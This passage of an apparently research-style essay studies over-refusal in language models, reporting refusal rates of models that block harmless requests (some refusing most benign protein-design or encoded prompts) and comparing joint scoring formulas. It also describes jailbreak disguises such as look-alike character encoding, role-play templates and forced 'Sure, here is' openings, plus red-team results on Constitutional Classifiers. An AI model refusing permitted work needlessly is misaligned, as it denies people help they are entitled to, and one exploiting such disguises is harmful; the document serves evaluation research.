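| Full refusals, by hand | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.4% | 0.76 |
| Full or partial refusals, by hand | 59.6% | 29.6% | 8.4% | 0.59 |
| Phrase matching | 48.4% | 26.8% | 13.2% | 0.61 |
| Full or partial refusals, GPT-4 as grader | 36.0% | 16.0% | 6.4% | 0.68 |

Phrase matching doubled GPT-4's count of full refusals, partly by mistaking replies such as condolences for a dead hamster for refusals. It can also miss refusals in unfamiliar wording. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier built to detect harmful answers can't identify needless refusals, because it correctly labels them as safe. The door-in-the-face study is more careful. It counts a refusal only if judges from two different model families agree, and it records blocks by the provider's own filters separately.

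Models may also have seen the test prompts, or similar ones, in training. XSTest has been public since 2023. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a public set of 262,000 training examples whose plain harmless prompts follow XSTest's categories. Training on such examples is a sensible way to reduce over-refusal, but it makes a good XSTest score weaker evidence of how a model handles other kinds of prompt. Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest but refused 38% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. The gap could be due to familiarity with XSTest or to OR-Bench's prompts being harder. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by writing new prompts with XSTest's method and comparing refusal rates on the new and original sets.

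### Harmless prompts in attack form

An attacker may disguise a harmful request, for example by encoding it or putting it inside a role-play. If evaluators disguise the harmful requests but send the harmless ones in plain text, a model that refuses anything oddly formatted gets a low ASR and a low over-refusal rate. To catch this, evaluators need to disguise the harmless requests too.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measured refusals of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They disguised the requests by replacing letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets and adding a template that told the model the text was encoded and asked it to work with the encoding. They also used the template with ordinary text to see which part of the disguise caused the refusals. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful requests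 refused, followed by the percentage of harmless ones.

| Model | Plain text | Template only | Template and encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

Llama refused harmless requests as often as encoded harmful ones, so it had stopped distinguishing between them. A test that sent only encoded harmful requests would still rank it first. Most of Llama's loss of discrimination came from the template alone, before any text was encoded. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the encoding caused the loss.

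Mistral, Llama and Qwen can stand in for the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling. In plain text, PGR for refusing harmful requests is a perfect 100%. With the full disguise:

PGR for refusing harmful requests = (98 − 91) / (88 − 91) = −233%

PGR for over-refusal = (99 − 64) / (33 − 64) = −113%

Both scores are negative, the first because the "student" did better than both reference models by refusing more harmful requests, and the second because it did worse than both by also refusing more harmless ones. In another run of the same test, Mistral and Qwen both refused 91% of the harmful requests, which would leave the first score undefined.

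An attack-only test can also miss real progress. The developers of Tülu 3 published the model at each stage of its training, which included harmless look-alikes. From the first stage to the last, refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, while refusals of encoded harmful ones fell from 99% to 94%. A test of harmful requests alone would show either no change or a slight decline. The difference between the two refusal rates, which Zhang and colleagues call the harm gap, rose by 26 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 38. Training improved plain-text behaviour by almost as much, so encoding the requests still worsened the final model's behaviour about as much as it had the first model's.

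These findings are for small open models, and they depend on how the requests are disguised. With mathematical bold letters instead, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, while Qwen refused 86% and 9%. Mistral refused everything because it couldn't read the letters. The grader also tended to count answers as refusals when they only repeated the encoded text, so the researchers discarded results that changed too much when they left those answers out.

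It may be reasonable to refuse all text in strange characters, since few people have a legitimate reason to write that way. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. Refusing every role-play or long, elaborate prompt would block many more legitimate requests. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts rewritten to resemble attacks of these kinds, and *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) uses a small sample of the dataset to test several models under different prompting strategies. Under the strategy that gave each model its lowest attack success rate (ASR), Claude had an ASR of 5% but refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Gemini had an ASR of 9% and refused 19%, while GPT-4.1 had an ASR of 16% and refused 4%. Claude's refusal rate is far above the figures in Anthropic's system card, although the models and prompts differ.

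The matched test is still rare. Zhang and colleagues checked 11 papers on attacks that transform the prompt, along with XSTest and OR-Bench, and describe the lack of such tests as a gap between the two fields. One benchmark had already put harmless text through ten ciphers, but only to see whether models could decode it. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a small version of the test for an attack detector. Attacks often force an answer to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", so the researchers made harmless prompts produce the same opening. The attacks were still clearly distinguishable from these prompts.

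In a weak-to-strong study with adaptive attacks, evaluators could take the final disguise the attacker used against each model, put a matching harmless request inside it, and count the refusals. One attempt per harmless request would be enough, even if the attacker had 200, because someone with an innocent question is unlikely to ask it that many times.

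## One score for attack resistance and over-refusal: four formulas on the same models

Joint scores combine the attack success rate (ASR) and the over-refusal rate into one number, and researchers can then compute PGR from the joint scores instead of from ASR alone. The choice of formula matters a great deal. In this invented example, the same student recovers anywhere from −72% to 150% of the gap:

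| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 60% | 30% | 40% | 150% |
| Over-refusal rate | 5% | 25% | 8% | 667% |
| Youden's J | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 59% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.563 | 0.724 | 0.726 | 99% |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.20 | 1.66 | −72% |
| ASR at 8% over-refusal (estimated) | 50.5% | 58.2% | 40% | −72% |

The 667% for over-refusal is a bad result. The ceiling refuses three points more look-alikes than the weak supervisor, and the student refuses 20 points more than the supervisor. The reference gap is therefore reversed, so a higher percentage means more over-refusal.

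In the formulas below, resistance is 1 − ASR and compliance is 1 − over-refusal rate.

### Youden's J

W. J. Youden proposed his index in 1950 for rating medical tests. Applied to refusals, it is:

J = resistance − over-refusal rate

The student's J is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, and its PGR is (0.45 − 0.35) / (0.52 − 0.35), or 59%. The student resists attacks 30 percentage points more often than its supervisor but also refuses look-alikes 20 points more often, so its net gain is 10 points, compared with 17 for the ceiling.

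J also appears under other names. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging models, uses a "balanced safety score", the average of the refusal rate on harmful prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones. This equals (1 + J) / 2 if every harmful prompt that doesn't get a harmful answer counts as refused. Because the score is then a linear rescaling of J, it gives the same PGR.

### The harmonic mean

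The harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary average when its two inputs differ, so a model can't score well by being good at only one thing:

harmonic mean = 2 × resistance × compliance / (resistance + compliance)

The student's harmonic mean is 2 × 0.70 × 0.75 / 1.45 = 0.724, almost the same as the ceiling's 0.726. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines safety and compliance this way to compare training methods.

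Unlike J, the harmonic mean can reward random refusals. Suppose developers don't train a student, but instead make the weak supervisor refuse a random 21% of the requests it would otherwise answer. Its resistance rises from 40% to 53% and its compliance falls from 95% to 75%. The harmonic mean rises from 0.56 to 0.62, a PGR of 34%, while J falls from 0.35 to 0.28.

### Signal detection and matched over-refusal

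Signal detection theory treats a model as if it gave each request a score for apparent harm and refused whenever the score passed a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines d′ as the distance between the groups in units of their spread, and the criterion as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

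d′ = z(resistance) − z(over-refusal rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(resistance) + z(over-refusal rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. The student's d′ is 0.52 − (−0.67), or 1.20, compared with its supervisor's 1.39, so by this measure the student is slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower criterion means that a model refuses more readily. The student's criterion is 0.08 and the supervisor's is 0.95, so the student resists more attacks because it is readier to refuse.

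The same model gives an estimate of each ASR if all three models refused 8% of look-alikes, as the ceiling does:

ASR at 8% over-refusal = 1 − Φ[z(0.08) + d′]

Φ is the inverse of z. The estimates are 50.5% for the weak supervisor, 58.2% for the student and 40% for the ceiling, which gives a PGR of −72%. If the common rate were 25%, PGR would be −85%. The choice of common rate changes the size of PGR, but the order of the models always matches their order by d′.

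The negative sign depends on the formulas' assumption that the scores of harmful and harmless requests are equally spread out. One pair of rates per model isn't enough to test this. If the harmful scores were more than about 1.25 times as spread out as the harmless ones, the student would do better than its supervisor at every matched rate. If they were twice as spread out, PGR at 8% would be +76%. A wider spread is plausible under attack, because some disguises work much better than others.

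Evaluators can avoid the assumption by adjusting the models until their over-refusal rates match, then attacking them again. System prompts may work for this. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. In every model, the criterion was lower with prompts that stressed refusing than with prompts that stressed answering, averaging 0.30 rather than 0.55. At a d′ of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also made models more likely to refuse without reliably improving d′. The automatic labels were rather noisy, since a human rater agreed with only 69% of a sample. The three most advanced models received at most 30 requests per prompt.

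Wang and colleagues added a one-sentence safety reminder to the system prompts of three Qwen3 models, and their results fit the same pattern. For the smallest model, average safety rose from 65.7% to 77.9% and over-refusal from 6.0% to 12.5%. The harmonic mean improved by 0.04 to 0.06 across the three models. But d′, calculated from the average rates, changed by at most 0.07 and fell slightly for one model, so by that measure the reminder mostly made the models more cautious.

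### Why the verdicts conflict

Each formula implies a rate of exchange between the two errors. The table shows how many extra points of over-refusal would cancel the benefit of a one-point fall in ASR, starting from each model:

| Formula | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| d′ | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower rate. The weak supervisor resists only 40% of attacks but answers 95% of look-alikes, so an extra point of resistance raises its score as much as 5.6 extra points of compliance. This favours the student, which resists more attacks. The d′ score gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, so raising over-refusal from 5% to 25% lowers it more than raising resistance from 40% to 70% increases it.

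J trades the two rates one for one everywhere, which sounds neutral but isn't. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, made this point about medical tests. In terms of refusals, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, the expected cost per request is:

expected cost = p × ASR × cost of a harmful answer + (1 − p) × over-refusal rate × cost of a wrongful refusal

Choosing the model with the best J minimizes this cost only if a harmful answer counts (1 − p) / p times as much as a wrongful refusal. Few people who report J have chosen that ratio deliberately. When half of the requests are harmful, the two errors count equally, which is what Youden said his index assumed. When a quarter are harmful, a harmful answer has to count three times as much, and when one in a thousand is harmful, 999 times as much.

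The attack budget also changes the results, because it affects resistance but not over-refusal. Suppose the attacker gets twice as many attempts, and each model is as likely to resist the second half as the first, independently. Resistance falls to 16% for the weak supervisor, 49% for the student and 36% for the ceiling. PGR rises from 59% to 76% with J, from 99% to 131% with the harmonic mean, and from −72% to about zero with d′. Although d′ is meant to separate a model's judgement from its caution, here it also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

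Finally, d′ needs more data than J. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per model, the reference gap is 2.2 standard errors from zero for J but only 0.8 for d′. The −72% would then be an unstable ratio, like those seen with the reward models. Moving the d′ gap to 2.5 standard errors from zero would take about 1,000 prompts of each kind.

### Models that refuse everything or nothing

A useful joint score should be low for models that ignore the content of requests. ASR alone does not meet this requirement, since a student that refuses everything would have a PGR of 300% in the invented example.

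| Model | ASR | Over-refusal | J | Harmonic mean | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never refuses | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses half of requests at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The second row assumes that every harmful request gets a harmful answer. All four formulas penalize the two extreme models, but the harmonic mean gives random refusals a score not far below the weak supervisor's 0.56. With a d′ of zero, the estimated ASR at 8% over-refusal is 92%, because a model that refuses 8% of requests at random refuses only 8% of the harmful ones.

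The zeros for d′ require a correction, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard one, which adds half a refusal to the count and one to the number of prompts:

corrected rate = (refusals + 0.5) / (prompts + 1)

With this correction, a model that refuses everything gets a d′ of exactly zero if there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On XSTest, which has 200 harmful and 250 harmless questions, it would get −0.07, which is close enough to zero not to matter. The correction is a bigger problem when models are good but not identical.

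*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides real examples of nearly all these cases. The study tested 19 models on 47 sets of protein-design requests. The requests in each set describe the same kind of task, but one targets an ordinary human protein and another targets a protein from a dangerous source, such as a toxin. The table gives refusal rates for these benign and "dual-use" versions. The harmonic means and d′ values are calculated from those rates, with the correction applied to d′.

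| Model | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | J | Harmonic mean | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 | 0.89 | 2.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32.3% | 0.677 | 0.81 | 3.32 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 0% | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Kimi refuses nearly everything and Llama refuses almost nothing. Every formula puts both far below the other two models. A ranking by overall refusal rate would put Kimi first of the 19.

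Grok and Sonnet are harder to compare because each is better on one rate. Grok scores higher on J and the harmonic mean, while Sonnet scores higher on d′. But Sonnet's d′ depends heavily on the correction. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving 235 responses per version, and three fewer refusals of dual-use requests would have put Sonnet's d′ below Grok's. Llama's d′ is higher than Kimi's because of a single refusal.

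### When neither model dominates

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both rates and better on one. The invented ceiling doesn't dominate the weak supervisor, because it is 20 points harder to attack but refuses three points more look-alikes. Whether training on true labels helped is therefore partly a value judgement. A weighted cost makes the judgement explicit:

cost = k × ASR + over-refusal rate

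The weight k is the number of points of over-refusal someone would accept to reduce ASR by one point. Lower costs are better. Setting k = 1 gives the same PGR as J.

| k | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Refuses everything | Never refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 605 | 325 | 408 | 142% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 125 | 85 | 88 | 108% | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 65 | 55 | 48 | 59% | 100 | 100 |
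| 0.5 | 35 | 40 | 28 | −71% | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 28 | 12 | 1,700% | 100 | 10 |

The ceiling beats the weak supervisor only if k is above 0.15. Below that, the gap is reversed, so at k = 0.1 the student has a PGR of 1,700% because it scores much worse than both reference models. The student beats its supervisor if k is above 0.67 and beats the ceiling if k is above 1.7. These three thresholds are more informative than any one PGR in the table, because readers can compare them with their own priorities.

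We can choose k using the expected cost. If one request in a thousand is harmful, k is about 0.1 when a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, 1 when it is 1,000 times as bad, and 10 when it is 10,000 times as bad. A ratio of 100 might be too high for an insult, and 10,000 is surely too low for help with a biological weapon.

With k = 10, a trivial model that refuses everything scores better than all three real models, and with k = 0.1, one that never refuses does. These results are right for these weights. If harmful answers are as bad as k = 10 implies, a model that gives them to 30% of attackers shouldn't handle these requests at all.

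Plotting the two rates avoids choosing a weight. With over-refusal on the horizontal axis and resistance on the vertical axis, better models lie further up and to the left. The ceiling is far above the weak supervisor and slightly to its right, while the student is higher still but much further right. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) notes that J is the vertical distance from the diagonal, where models refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often. A reader with a particular k can also draw lines of equal score, which rise one point for every k points to the right. The plot gives no ranking when neither model dominates, and sometimes no ranking is justified.

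The simplest option is to report the two changes separately. The student lowered ASR by 30 points and raised over-refusal by 20, while the ceiling lowered ASR by 20 and raised over-refusal by three. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports over-refusal, lost accuracy and added computation as separate side effects of each defence. Separate PGRs would be much less helpful, as the 667% at the start shows.

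### A published defence: Constitutional Classifiers

The formulas often agree when an improvement is large. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers that block content related to chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement of the paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), ASR fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

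J improved by 81.6 − 0.38, or about 81 points. This doesn't require the original refusal rate, which cancels in the subtraction. The other formulas do require it, so the table shows two assumed values:

| Assumed refusal rate before | J | Harmonic mean | d′ | Estimated ASR with no extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 → 0.94 | 0.25 → 0.97 | 1.25 → 3.91 | 5.7% |
| 5% | 0.09 → 0.90 | 0.24 → 0.95 | 0.56 → 3.32 | 4.7% |

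Every formula shows a large improvement under either assumption. The estimate in the last column, which again relies on equal spreads, implies that the developers could have avoided all the extra refusals and still kept ASR below 6%.

A weighted sum of harmful answers and wrongful refusals shows when the classifiers are worth using. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack like those in the test, then in 100,000 conversations the classifiers prevent about 0.8 harmful answers and cause about 380 extra refusals. Leaving aside the extra computing cost, they are worth using if a harmful answer is at least 466 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That is easy to argue for chemical weapons, but the same rates might not justify the classifiers for milder harms.

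The result also depends on what users ask. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. If the unguarded model would have answered all the flagged GPQA questions, J would improve by about 56 points instead of 81 for users who ask questions like those in GPQA.

Sharma and colleagues chose the classifiers' thresholds to get the highest detection rate that kept false alarms below fixed limits on several sets of harmless prompts, rather than to maximize a joint score. This is close to comparing models at a matched over-refusal rate. I expect most developers think this way, since they know roughly how many wrongful refusals their users will tolerate. An earlier prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing, but Anthropic considered it impractical partly because it refused too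 many harmless queries.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, went further and matched the refusal rates by measurement, setting both the older type of defence and a new one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Testers then found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older type and two in 226,000 on the new one. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, so these figures aren't ASRs. The new defence's rate per attempt was about half the older type's, but the counts are small. If both defences were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, the new one would do at least this well about one time in four.

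The final version seems to have improved on both attack resistance and over-refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries, 87% below the original system's 0.38%, and one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If both improvements are real, there is no need to choose a formula to rank the new system above the old one.

### Is one number worth having?

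People choosing between models have to rank them, and so does any automated search. In the GLM-4-32B experiment, a joint score could have steered the agents away from over-refusing methods during the search, so the researchers would not have had to reject those methods afterwards. Without an explicit formula, researchers still weigh attack resistance against over-refusal, but informally and after they have seen which method wins.

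One objection is that J, the harmonic mean and d′ weigh attack resistance against over-refusal in ways few readers would guess. In the example, that weighting determines whether the student improved at all. One response is to use a weighted cost with a published k, fixed before the test. Another is to set a limit on over-refusal and rank the models that meet it by ASR. A limit is easier to explain than a weight, but it is also a value judgement, and it treats models just above and just below it very differently.

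Joint scores also depend on the mix of prompts, which is harder to fix. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) scores each answer by its helpfulness, from 0 to 1, makes the score negative if the answer is unsafe, and averages over all answers. Suppose that in the invented example every refusal scores 0 and every other answer is fully helpful. With equally many harmful and harmless prompts, the average is half of J, and PGR is 59%. If the models behave the same way but there are three harmful prompts for every harmless one, PGR is 123%, and with three harmless prompts for every harmful one, it is −273%.

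J and the other formulas based on separate rates don't have this problem, but they still depend on which prompts represent each side. When Weidener and colleagues replaced the dual-use prompts with 15 clearly dangerous ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rose from 0.132 to 0.922. Gemini went from well below Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.671 both times, to well above it. The researchers call a single J "underspecified" for this reason. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so it is debatable whether a model should refuse them at all.

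An average over several benchmarks can hide the same problem. With the final training method from Wang and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3 model's safety score rose from 65.7% to 98.9%, while its average over-refusal across five tests stayed at 6.0%. That average combines a drop from 19.8% to 6.0% on OR-Bench's hard prompts with a rise from an average of 2.6% to 6.0% on the other four tests. The harmless-but-sensitive training prompts also came from OR-Bench. The gain in safety is probably still worth the added refusals for most uses, but a joint score based on the five-test average would not reflect them.
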